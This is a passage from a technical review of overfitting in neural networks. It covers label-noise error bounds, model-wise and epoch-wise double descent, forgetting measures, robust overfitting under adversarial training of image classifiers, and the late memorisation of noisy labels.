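where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. Low error requires $w$ to point mostly along the signal. But in a flipped example the signal points to the wrong side, so the example's random part has to outweigh it:

$$-y_i \, (\epsilon_i \cdot w) \ge 1 + \mu \cdot w$$

We now average this over the roughly $\rho n$ flipped examples. The random vectors mostly cancel, so their average has length only about $\sigma\sqrt{p/(\rho n)} = \sigma\sqrt{r/\rho}$. The left side therefore cannot exceed about $\|w\|\,\sigma\sqrt{r/\rho}$, and neither can $\mu \cdot w$. Substituting this limit into the error formula gives a lower bound on the error of about $\Phi(-\sqrt{r/\rho})$. The bound rises with label noise and falls with more parameters per example, which agrees with the experiment on width. Earlier theorems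 cover models whose number of parameters grows faster than $n \log n$, where even interpolating noisy labels can be harmless.

But the floor can be very low. It is about 1.3% with two parameters per example and 40% wrong labels, and below one in a trillion with ten parameters per example and 20% wrong labels. The theorem shows that the harm need not vanish with more data, but it gives no reason to expect drops as large as those seen in ResNets. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how the number of parameters in the linear model corresponds to the number in a neural network. The third part is also a loose match, since training stops within one epoch, before any example is repeated.

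### Double descent in model size

The benefit of extra width on noisy data is an example of *double descent*, a pattern Belkin and colleagues found and named, in which test error falls a second time as models get larger. The error first follows the classical U, falling and then rising to a peak near the *interpolation threshold*, the model size just large enough to fit every training example. Beyond the threshold, the error often falls below the bottom of the U.

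Their clearest demonstration is with a model simpler than a neural network. It uses fixed random wave patterns to compute $N$ features from an image of a digit, and training sets only the weight on each feature. With 10,000 training images, the threshold is at $N = 10{,}000$, where the model fits the training data but is useless for classifying new digits. Its accuracy recovers sharply with more features.

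At the threshold, essentially one set of weights fits the data, and training has to use it even if the weights are huge and cancel one another only on the training images. With more features, many sets of weights fit perfectly. Belkin and colleagues chose the set with the smallest norm (the square root of the summed squared weights), which tends to give a smoother function. In their example, which fit ten points on a line, the norm, adjusted for the number of features, was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000.

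They found a similar curve for ordinary neural networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits. Test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, which matches their rule of one parameter per image per class. Many ImageNet networks have fewer parameters than this rule requires, and Belkin and colleagues think the classical U-shaped curve describes them better. A ResNet50 may therefore be too small for a second descent, which could also explain why Wen and colleagues saw none in their 500-epoch ImageNet run.

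The pattern isn't specific to deep learning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to about three decades before Belkin and colleagues' work and shows it in both a linear model and a ResNet-18.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, tested for double descent in modern image classifiers. They varied the number of filters in a ResNet18 and trained every version for 4,000 epochs with data augmentation. On CIFAR-10 with the original labels, test error levelled off but did not peak around the threshold where the network is just large enough to fit the training set. When they replaced some training labels with random wrong ones, test error did peak. The peak grew with the share of wrong labels and moved towards larger networks, because more wrong labels take more capacity to fit. Data augmentation also moved the threshold towards larger networks.

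On CIFAR-100, Nakkiran and colleagues found a peak in test error without adding label noise, both for ResNets and for a five-layer convolutional network. They suggest that a mismatch between the true pattern and the patterns a network can express acts much like noise, because the network has to fit the part it cannot express as if it were random. The theory of linear models supports this explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues also found a prominent peak in robust error when they used adversarial training without label noise.

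Peaks are less common in practice than these experiments might suggest. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) confirms that label noise strengthens the peak but concludes that a peak at the threshold does not always occur in deep learning. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), studies of how vision transformers improve with size generally do not show double descent, and practices such as early stopping can remove it. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Deep double descent*, describes the effect in networks trained without early stopping or regularisation. Most classifiers in ordinary use are also well below or well above the threshold.

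### Double descent in training time

A single network can go through the same sequence as training continues. Its test error falls, rises while the network fits the wrong labels, and falls again, which is *epoch-wise double descent*. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the curve depended on the size of the network:

| Network | Test error during training |
|---|---|
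| Too small to fit the training set | Falls throughout |
| Barely able to fit it | Falls, then rises |
| Large | Falls, rises, then falls again |

Early stopping clearly helps in the middle case. For a large network, the best time to stop depends on how far the second descent goes. Nakkiran and colleagues found that with 10% wrong labels, the final error could be lower than the error at the first minimum, in which case stopping at the first sign of overfitting would have produced a worse network.

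To bring size and time under one rule, they defined the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure $\mathcal{T}$ on data from a source $D$:

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\epsilon}(\mathcal{T}) = \max\left\{ n : \mathbb{E}_{S \sim D^n}\left[\mathrm{Error}_S(\mathcal{T}(S))\right] \le \epsilon \right\}$$

The effective model complexity (EMC) is the largest number of examples that the training procedure can fit with an average training error of at most $\epsilon$. The procedure includes the architecture, the optimiser and the number of epochs, so training for longer raises the EMC. For example, 50 epochs might be enough to fit 20,000 noisy images and 500 epochs enough for 80,000. If the network trains on 50,000 images, its EMC would then pass the number of training images somewhere between 50 and 500 epochs. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that extra complexity lowers test error when the EMC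 is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may raise it when the two are close.

The conjecture is hard to refute in this form because Nakkiran and colleagues have no principled way to choose $\epsilon$ (they use 0.1) and don't specify how far above or below is far enough. Some later evidence fits the conjecture well. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), convolutional networks trained for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels showed epoch-wise double descent only if they were wide enough to interpolate.

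*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) offers a competing explanation, in which a network learns different things at different speeds and the error for each follows its own U-shaped curve over time. If one part has begun to overfit while another is still improving, their combined error can rise and then fall. The paper shows that this can happen in models with fewer parameters than examples, so crossing the interpolation threshold can't be the only cause. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) reaches a related conclusion from linear models that learn features of different scales at different rates.

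### Separating clean and wrongly labelled examples

Average training loss hides which examples a network is learning at any moment. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, therefore tracked correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. They changed 30% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and trained three fully connected networks, with two, four and six hidden layers, using a very low learning rate. The largest ran for 100,000 epochs and the other two for a million. Only the largest showed double descent:

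| Epochs | Correctly labelled training images | Wrongly labelled training images | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Network learns them | Network does not fit the wrong labels | Falls |
| 100–7,000 | Fit continues to improve | Network learns the wrong labels | Rises |
| 7,000–100,000 | Close fit | Close fit, with loss still falling slightly | Falls |

Test loss thus rose while the network was learning the wrong labels and began to fall again once it fitted most of them well, so the second descent did not require the network to unlearn them.

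The smaller networks make the result harder to interpret. By the end they fitted both groups of images about as closely as the largest network did, but the four-layer network's test loss stagnated and the two-layer network's rose. This is a poor match for the three regimes of Nakkiran and colleagues, although Kubo and colleagues see one. Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with the smallest networks improving throughout and the medium ones getting worse late in training. Even the smallest network here has about 3.7 million parameters, or about seven for each pairing of a training image with a class. By Belkin and colleagues' count, all three networks are well past the interpolation threshold, so passing it doesn't guarantee a second descent.

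To look for a cause inside the networks, Kubo and colleagues compared a hidden layer's average activity on correctly and wrongly labelled images of each class, for instance frogs labelled "frog" and frogs labelled something else. The two averages were nearly parallel at first and diverged as the network learned the wrong labels, most of all in layers near the output. Test images that the network classified correctly produced activity close to that of the correctly labelled training images, while misclassified test images produced activity more like that of the wrongly labelled ones.

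Kubo and colleagues propose that the largest network keeps the general pattern in one set of pathways and stores the wrong labels in others. But the four-layer network separated the two groups about as well and had no second descent, so separation alone isn't enough to produce one. They also found a single unit in the largest network's second hidden layer whose activity grew very large around when the test loss began to fall. Similar units appeared late in training in the smaller networks, but the test loss didn't recover there. The unit's timing in the largest network is suggestive, but the experiment doesn't show that the unit causes the improvement.

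Kubo and colleagues describe the final state as benign overfitting. This description is too favorable if the term requires near-optimal test error, because fully connected networks do poorly on CIFAR-10 even when trained on the true labels, as Zhang and colleagues' networks did.

### The forget fraction

Without added label noise the hump in test error usually disappears, but some of the underlying losses may remain. Stern and colleagues measure them with the score $F_e$, which they call the *forget fraction*. Let $T$ be the test set, $E$ the last epoch, and $M_e$ the set of test images that the network misclassifies at epoch $e$. Write $acc(e, S)$ for accuracy at epoch $e$ on a set $S$. The forget fraction and its counterpart $L_e$ are

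$$F_e = \frac{acc(e, M_E)\,|M_E|}{|T|}, \qquad L_e = \frac{acc(E, M_e)\,|M_e|}{|T|}$$

$F_e$ is thus the share of test images lost between epoch $e$ and the end, and $L_e$ is the share gained. The share that the network gets right both times equals $acc(e,T) - F_e$ and also $acc(E,T) - L_e$, so

$$acc(E,T) = acc(e,T) + L_e - F_e$$

Suppose a network classifies 7,400 of 10,000 test images correctly at epoch 60 and 7,800 at the end. The 2,200 images it gets wrong at the end include 300 that it had right at epoch 60, so $F_{60}$ is $300/10{,}000$, or 3%. It also corrects 700 of its 2,600 errors from epoch 60, so $L_{60}$ is 7%. The identity gives $74 + 7 - 3 = 78\%$. Accuracy rose by four points, but the accuracy curve would not show the 300 lost images. Late-stage overfitting occurs when $F_e$ exceeds $L_e$ for some epoch.

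Tracking individual images also clarifies double descent, in which test accuracy falls and then recovers. Stern and Weinshall (2024), in *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge*, tracked test images in networks trained on noisy labels. Most of the images that the networks began to get right during the recovery were ones they had not got right before. The networks regained few of the images they had lost while memorising the wrong labels. Most of the training images that still had a high loss at that stage were correctly labelled, so the recovery seems to come from learning difficult but genuine patterns.

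The damage under label noise is large enough to matter in practice. With 40% of CIFAR-100's labels randomly changed, a ResNet-18 with early stopping reached 59.0% test accuracy, and the averaging method that Stern and colleagues also used on clean data raised this to 67.4%. On CIFAR-100N, where the wrong labels come from human annotators, the same method raised accuracy from 54.5% to 63.0%. Averaging versions of the network saved at regular intervals gave 66.5% and 60.4% on the two datasets, so much of the gain here also comes from averaging in general.

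### How much of the forgetting is fluctuation?

A network's answers on borderline images can fluctuate from one epoch to the next. Suppose 8% of test images are so close to a class boundary that the network has a 50% chance of classifying each one correctly, independently at every epoch. A quarter of them, or 2% of the test set, would be right at a given epoch and wrong at the end. $F_e$ and $L_e$ would then both be 2%, even though there was no systematic loss.

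Stern and colleagues argue that chance flipping does not fully explain the losses they found. Networks had classified many of the lost images correctly for much of training, but this is weak evidence by itself, because a network that classified an image by coin toss would also be right about half the time. The last epoch at which the network got each lost image right is more informative. Under coin tosses, these epochs would cluster at the very end of training, but Stern and Weinshall found a dense span of epochs in which the network classified many images correctly for the last time. A falling learning rate could produce a similar pattern, since it makes the weights settle and the flipping stop before training ends.

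Forgetting also increases with less data and larger networks, the conditions that classical theory associates with overfitting. $F_e$ was much larger when a ResNet18 trained on only 10% of CIFAR-100 than when it had more data. This might reflect a larger number of borderline images, because a network trained on little data is less accurate. That explanation is less plausible for the growth of $F_e$ with size in the ConvNeXt networks, which were about equally accurate.

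Forgetting also seems to follow patterns on training images. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a network forgot a training image, meaning that it misclassified an image it had previously classified correctly. It forgot some images often and others never, and these tendencies carried over between architectures. But a stable set of borderline images would produce the same pattern, so the finding doesn't prove that the forgetting is lasting.

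In *On Local Overfitting and Forgetting in Deep Neural Networks*, Stern, Yaacoby and Weinshall (2025) make an argument that depends less on counting flips. They analysed deep linear networks, which stack layers without the nonlinear steps of ordinary networks, so their behaviour can be calculated exactly. These networks first learn the directions in which the data vary most. The theory predicts that, among the images a network eventually forgets, those whose content lies mostly along these directions are forgotten sooner, other things being equal. The researchers found that their theoretical account correlates with what real deep networks forget, a correlation that purely random forgetting would not produce.

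These results make it likely that some of the forgetting is systematic, but they don't show how much. A useful comparison would be the number of test images on which two equally accurate networks disagree when they differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. The closest thing to a measure of the forgetting's practical importance is the change in ImageNet accuracy from combining saved versions of each of the three ConvNeXt networks. The small network went from 83.21% to 83.17%, the middle one from 83.31% to 83.57%, and the large one from 82.92% to 83.96%. The large network rose from least to most accurate of the three, but combining versions saved at regular intervals did almost as well, at 83.86%.

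## What changes under adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the same networks, images and optimiser as standard training, but after a long run the final model is no longer nearly as good as the best one reached during training. Rice and colleagues found this problem, called robust overfitting, on all four image datasets they tried.

### The learning curve

The main run on CIFAR-10 trained a Wide ResNet, a residual network with extra filters in every layer, for 200 epochs. The batch size of 128, the weight decay and the starting learning rate of 0.1 are all common in standard training. The run differed from standard training by attacking each batch with ten PGD steps of size 2/255 within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255.

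Robust test error fell abruptly to 43.2% just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling. The test error varied by only about 0.4 points over the last five epochs, so the rise is far too large to be random fluctuation.

The table gives their results in per cent. "Best" is the epoch with the lowest robust test error, and "final" is the average of the last five epochs. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

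| Dataset | Norm and radius | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Rise | Standard error, same best epoch | Standard error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
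| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, probably 3 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

On the small datasets, the rise is milder under $\ell_2$ perturbations, but this may only be because the attack is weaker. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length about 1.7, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit of 128/255.

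The ImageNet figures are less certain than the others. Rice and colleagues continued training two published robust networks instead of training from scratch. The results were noisy, and the final robust error in the $\ell_\infty$ run varied by about 9 points from epoch to epoch. The $\ell_2$ radius is also unclear. The published version gives 76/255 in a table and 128/255 in the text, while an appendix to the preprint gives 3. The last is the most plausible, because a single attack step, of size 0.5, would overshoot a radius of 76/255.

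Training with a single-step attack, which takes less computation, also led to robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, with robust error rising from 53.7% to 59.8%. This is different from *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network trained on single-step attacks suddenly loses almost all its robustness to multi-step ones. Attacking the training images with PGD reveals catastrophic overfitting, whereas robust overfitting appears only on test images, under the same attack used in training.

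### Clean accuracy in the same runs

In the main CIFAR-10 run, robust error (error on perturbed images) rose by 8.2 points, while standard test error fell slightly over the same epochs, from 13.9% to 13.4%. Someone tracking only clean accuracy would have seen no reason to stop training.

Among the other runs, standard error also fell on SVHN and on CIFAR-100 with $\ell_\infty$ training, but it rose by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 with $\ell_2$ training. On ImageNet it rose by 13.5 and 23.1 points, which looks more like a general loss of accuracy than a selective loss of robustness. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a different recipe on CIFAR-10 and found that clean accuracy ended about 2 points below its highest value, compared with about 9 points for robust accuracy (100% minus robust error). Robust overfitting is often described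 as leaving clean accuracy stable, which is a fair summary for the small datasets but not for ImageNet.

The standard error is stable but higher than under standard training. At 13.4%, it is about twice that of the ResNet-110 that Recht and colleagues tested on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, mainly try to explain the contrast between clean and robust performance. On CIFAR-10 test images, adversarial training gives over 80% clean accuracy but only about 50% robust accuracy. Li and Li use "robust overfitting" to mean the generalisation gap in robust performance, not the late rise in robust test error.

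### Smoother learning-rate schedules

The timing on CIFAR-10 suggests that the abrupt cut in the learning rate might itself cause the trouble. Rice and colleagues tested this with a smaller network, a ResNet18, and four gentler schedules:

- many small cuts, each of 0.01, over 500 epochs
- a straight-line decrease from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150
- a smooth cosine curve from 0.1 to zero
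- a cyclic schedule that rises to 0.2 and then falls to zero

Robust test error still rose after its low point under these schedules, though more smoothly, and none of them reached an error as low as the abrupt schedule's best. The cyclic schedule had its best epoch near the end of training, but extending it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final network worse.

They also varied how far the abrupt schedule cut the learning rate. Cutting it to 0.006 instead of 0.01 lowered the best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%, while cutting it only to 0.05 raised the error to 49.3%. Robust overfitting followed in each case. On SVHN, where training started at a rate of 0.01, overfitting began before any cut. Robust overfitting therefore doesn't require an abrupt cut, although it may require a low learning rate.

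Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, propose that cutting the learning rate first helps robust generalization by damping random movement of the weights, and that increasingly sharp curvature of the loss then harms it.

### Wider networks

More capacity lowers robust error but doesn't remove robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width factor of a 28-layer Wide ResNet from 10 to 20, the best robust error during training fell from 43.2% to 41.8%, and the final error fell from 51.4% to 48.8%. The gap between the best and final errors shrank only from 8.2 to 7.0 percentage points.

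Wen and colleagues' wider networks also lost less accuracy late in standard training with flipped labels, but their peak hardly changed.

The final robust error also shows double descent as network size increases. If longer training only added complexity, it should eventually reduce the error too. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, extra epochs increased robust error even though widening the network reduced it, so they treat double descent and robust overfitting as separate phenomena.

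A second descent could in principle occur after epoch 200, when their runs ended. Wang and colleagues trained for much longer, though with a different recipe, and saw no sign of one. A Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone ended with 46.2% robust accuracy after 400 epochs and 45.8% in a separate run of 800 epochs. The best epochs in the two runs were 86 and 88, respectively.

### Weight penalties, augmentation and extra images

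Rice and colleagues then tried to prevent the rise with regularisers, again on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet18. For most regularisers, they tested several strengths and kept the best. An $\ell_1$ penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and an $\ell_2$ penalty is ordinary weight decay. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels. For the table's last row, they added 500,000 images from Tiny Images, labelled by a standard classifier. All figures are test errors in per cent.

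| Method | Best robust error | Final robust error | Final standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 | 18.2 |
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 | 15.9 |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 46.4 | 51.4 or 55.2 | 15.7 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| Extra images | 40.2 | 47.1 | 23.0 |

For early stopping, "final" means the network selected using held-out images. No other method ended with a lower robust error than early stopping. Cutout and mixup came within about two points of it, but mixup reduced clean accuracy by five points.

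The reported results for the $\ell_2$ penalty are also inconsistent. The main table, in both the preprint and the published version, gives a final error of 55.2%, but the appendix gives 51.4%. The text calls $\ell_2$ the best explicit penalty, which would be true only if the error were 51.4%, yet the appendix also lists a rise of 8.8 points, which fits only 55.2%. On either figure, the penalty did much worse than early stopping.

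Strong weight penalties stopped robust error from rising, but only by keeping the model from fitting the training data closely, so training and test robust error were equally high. Weaker penalties did not prevent overfitting. Similarly, longer cutout patches reduced the late rise in robust error but did not eliminate it.

With extra images, by contrast, the smoothed test curve stayed fairly flat. The 6.9-point difference between best and final error comes mostly from large swings between epochs, which spanned almost 10 points. The best error, 40.2%, is the lowest value in a fluctuating series, so it somewhat understates the typical error. Still, adding images was the only method that clearly improved on early stopping when combined with it, and earlier researchers had reached 38.5% with extra images and a larger network.

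### Early stopping and later algorithms

Early stopping works well here because the best epoch is easy to find. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and kept the network from the epoch with the best validation performance. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the epoch with the lowest robust test error.

Rice and colleagues matched the apparent gains of more elaborate methods by using ordinary PGD training and keeping the network from the best epoch. One of the strongest methods at the time was TRADES, which trains on clean images and adds a penalty when a perturbation changes the network's predictions. Its reported robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%. With the same architecture and 20-step attack, Rice and colleagues got 42.3%.

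TRADES depended on stopping early. Its released code ends training at epoch 76, one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate, when robust error dips. When Rice and colleagues trained it for 200 epochs with later learning rate cuts, its robust error rose from a best of 44.1% to 50.6% at the end. Anyone comparing a TRADES network from the dip with a PGD network from the end of training would therefore attribute to the algorithm an improvement that came from the choice of epoch.

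They extended this conclusion to virtually all recent improvements on PGD training. The claim covered methods available in early 2020, and some later ones did better. On AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that is stronger than PGD, Wang and colleagues list 53.4% robust accuracy for the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues and 56.2% for a method from the same year that also perturbs the weights during training. The

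 second method used a narrower network.

Other later methods reduce the late decline. Knowledge distillation, for example, trains a network partly on another network's predicted probabilities instead of on a single correct label. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) cites an improvement from 41% to 48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with such softened labels. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes BETA-AT, which recasts adversarial training as two nested optimisation problems. Its last network performed about as well as its best. When every method used early stopping, however, BETA-AT was only comparable to the older ones, so it did not clearly raise peak performance.

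### How the effect depends on the perturbation radius

Adversarial training with a radius of zero is the same as standard training, so increasing the radius moves gradually from one to the other. Wei and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. The late decline in robust test accuracy became more severe as the radius increased.

*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that the robust generalisation gap also grows with the radius, over radii from 0 to 8/255. The gap was already large at 2/255, where Wei and colleagues saw relatively little late-stage overfitting.

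Above a radius of 8/255, the trend in late-stage overfitting reverses, at least in percentage points. The first three columns after the radius come from Wei and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18. The last column divides the loss by the best accuracy.

| Training radius | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Loss (points) | Share of best accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 5.3 | 11% |
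| 12/255 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 10% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that very large radii weaken robust overfitting because the network learns fewer of the features it would later lose. But the share of accuracy lost hardly changes, so the losses may be smaller only because the peaks are lower. The increase up to a radius of 8/255 is more useful for comparing the two kinds of training, because it indicates that the problem grows gradually with the size of the perturbations.

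### Training with large generated datasets

Recent training methods add large numbers of artificial images from a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. On CIFAR-10, this nearly eliminates robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues trained the same Wide ResNet for 400 epochs with different amounts of generated data. Their diffusion model had learned only from CIFAR-10, so the experiment used no outside photographs. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent against a 40-step PGD attack.

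| Generated images | Best epoch | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 55.66 | 46.47 | −9.19 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 56.96 | 50.02 | −6.94 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 59.85 | 54.95 | −4.90 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 61.69 | 60.32 | −1.37 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 63.85 | 63.69 | −0.16 |
| 1 million | 394 | 64.67 | 64.50 | −0.17 |
| 50 million | 395 | 65.35 | 65.23 | −0.12 |

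All runs had the same number of training steps, and each epoch contained 50,000 images. In the runs with generated data, 15,000 of these were original photographs and 35,000 were generated. Over 400 epochs, the network therefore saw each original about 120 times in each of those runs. It saw each generated image about 280 times when there were 50,000 of them, but only 28 times when there were 500,000. The improvement down the table thus comes from greater variety among the generated images, with less repetition of each.

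With enough generated data, longer training helps again. With 20 million images and larger batches, final robust accuracy rose from 64.8% in a 400-epoch run to 68.4% in a 2,400-epoch run, and in every run the last epoch was within 0.2 points of the best. Hoffer and colleagues found a similar benefit from long runs in standard training.

The resemblance is incomplete, because training accuracy also fell as Wang and colleagues added generated images. They suggest that the network lacked the capacity to use them all. Their results show that robust overfitting isn't inevitable, but not that a network can fit an adversarial training set almost perfectly without harm, as standard networks often do with clean images.

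The quality of the generated images matters too. Training on one million images made with 5 diffusion steps gave a robust accuracy of 57.8% on AutoAttack, compared with 63.4% when the process took 20 steps. With a million high-quality images, cutout and four other elaborate augmentation schemes all did slightly worse on AutoAttack than ordinary cropping and flipping.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) still use this approach in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, and call it arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. They also train the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal representations of the images. This addition raised a vision transformer's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.3% to 72.0% when training with 50 million generated images.

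The ImageNet experiments started from networks pretrained on other data and used 4 million generated images. At a radius of 4/255, the generated images raised a ConvNeXt's robust accuracy from 49.4% to 54.3%, and matching the representations raised it further to 56.4%. These results compare training recipes, not epochs of one run, so they don't establish whether the late decline has disappeared on ImageNet as it has on CIFAR-10.

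## What networks learn early and what they memorise late

One explanation for the damage done by wrong labels is the order in which networks learn. They first fit patterns that many training images share, such as the outline of a truck, and only later fit the exceptions. With clean labels, few exceptions remain late in training, and most are correctly labelled, so fitting them does little harm. If an experimenter has changed 20% of the labels, the network still has about a fifth of the training set to memorise at that stage.

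This order is plausible because gradient descent averages over examples. If 500 images share a pattern, their gradients push the weights in similar directions and add up, while the peculiar details of single images push in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains that deep linear networks, where theorists can calculate the order exactly, memorise noise late. For ordinary networks, the evidence is mostly experimental.

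### Learning from real and random labels

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues compared how networks learn real data and noise. They trained two-layer perceptrons with 4,096 units per layer on MNIST and a small AlexNet-style network on CIFAR-10. Like Zhang and colleagues, they replaced some or all of the labels with random ones, or the images with Gaussian noise.

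If a network memorised every image separately, all of them should be about equally hard to learn. To test this, Arpit and colleagues trained a perceptron for a single epoch from 100 different random starts and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. On noise images, the error rates of individual examples differed no more than they would by chance. Real images with random labels fell in between, which suggests that the network learned some shared patterns even when the labels were random.

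They also measured how strongly each training example affected the loss after later updates. In a very small network trained on 1,000 shrunken images of digits, only some of the real examples had a large effect, but nearly all the random ones did. Adding training examples also increased the time needed to fit the data perfectly, and the increase was much larger when the data contained noise images. This makes sense if a new real image mostly repeats patterns the network has already learned, while a new noise image has to be memorised.

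The most direct evidence on timing comes from runs in which 20 to 80% of the labels were random. Validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. The network's decision boundaries also became more complicated. Arpit and colleagues measured this by the share of validation images whose predicted class they could change with a perturbation of at most 0.3 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. This share rose sharply as the network fitted the random labels. It also rose during training on clean data, but levelled off at a lower value.

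Kubo and colleagues later saw the same order when they tracked correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. Arpit and colleagues define memorisation as whatever networks do when trained on noise, but *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that networks can learn from noise inputs as well as memorise them, which makes the contrast between real data and noise less sharp.

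Researchers disagree more strongly about whether networks need to memorise at all. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout could greatly limit the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones, which suggested that memorisation is unnecessary. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, points out that almost all the regularised networks still fitted the real training labels nearly perfectly but reached at most 78% test accuracy, so they must have memorised many real examples. Only two regularisers kept training accuracy down to about 97%, and with those two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower test accuracy.

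### Separate time scales in a two-layer network

The order of learning matters less if memorisation follows almost immediately. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, calculated how long the delay lasts in a simple network with $m$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, each $w_i$ is a list of first-layer weights with length 1, and the $a_i$ are the second-layer weights. Each input $x$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the correct output depends on only one direction $u$ in that space:

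$$y = \varphi(u \cdot x) + \varepsilon$$

This is a *single-index model*. To learn its feature, the network has to turn the $w_i$ towards $u$. The random term $\varepsilon$, with standard deviation $\tau$, is similar to wrong labels in that the network can fit it only by memorising.

Training lowers the squared error on $n$ examples by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The $w_i$ start in random directions, and all the $a_i$ start at the same value, which doesn't depend on $m$. Montanari and Urbani let $n$, $d$ and $m$ grow large while keeping $\alpha = n/(md)$ fixed. In their main examples $\alpha$ is 0.3, or about 3.3 first-layer weights per training example. They measure time $t$ in units that let each hidden unit learn at a speed independent of $m$. Training then has three regimes:

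| Time | Second-layer weights | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Stay at order 1 | Falls | Falls almost equally |
| Between 1 and $m$ | Grow, but stay far below $\sqrt{m}$ | Falls slowly | Stays roughly constant |
| Order $m$ and later | Reach order $\sqrt{m}$ | Falls to zero | Rises |

In the first regime, the network learns the feature. If its nonlinearity suits the target, the training and test errors both approach $\tau^2/2$, the lowest test error possible given the noise (the loss is half the squared error). In the second, the gap between the errors grows but remains negligible in a very wide network. In the third, the network memorises the noise and loses the feature, as the alignment of the $w_i$ with $u$ shrinks to order $1/\sqrt{m}$. Montanari and Urbani call this *feature unlearning*.

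To see why the third regime starts later in wider networks, we can ask how large the second-layer weights must be to fit noise. Write $\bar a$ for the average of $|a_i|$. By a theorem of Peter Bartlett, the network's ability to match random outputs is at most proportional to $\bar a\sqrt{d/n}$. Since $n = \alpha m d$, this equals $\bar a/\sqrt{\alpha m}$. To fit noise of size $\tau$, the network therefore needs

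$$\bar a \ge C\,\tau\sqrt{\alpha m}$$

where $C$ depends only on the nonlinearity. Wider networks thus need larger second-layer weights, but these weights at first drift by an amount proportional to only $t/m$. The drift becomes substantial when $t$ is comparable to $m$. Feature learning still takes a time of order 1, so widening the network lengthens the interval between learning and overfitting.

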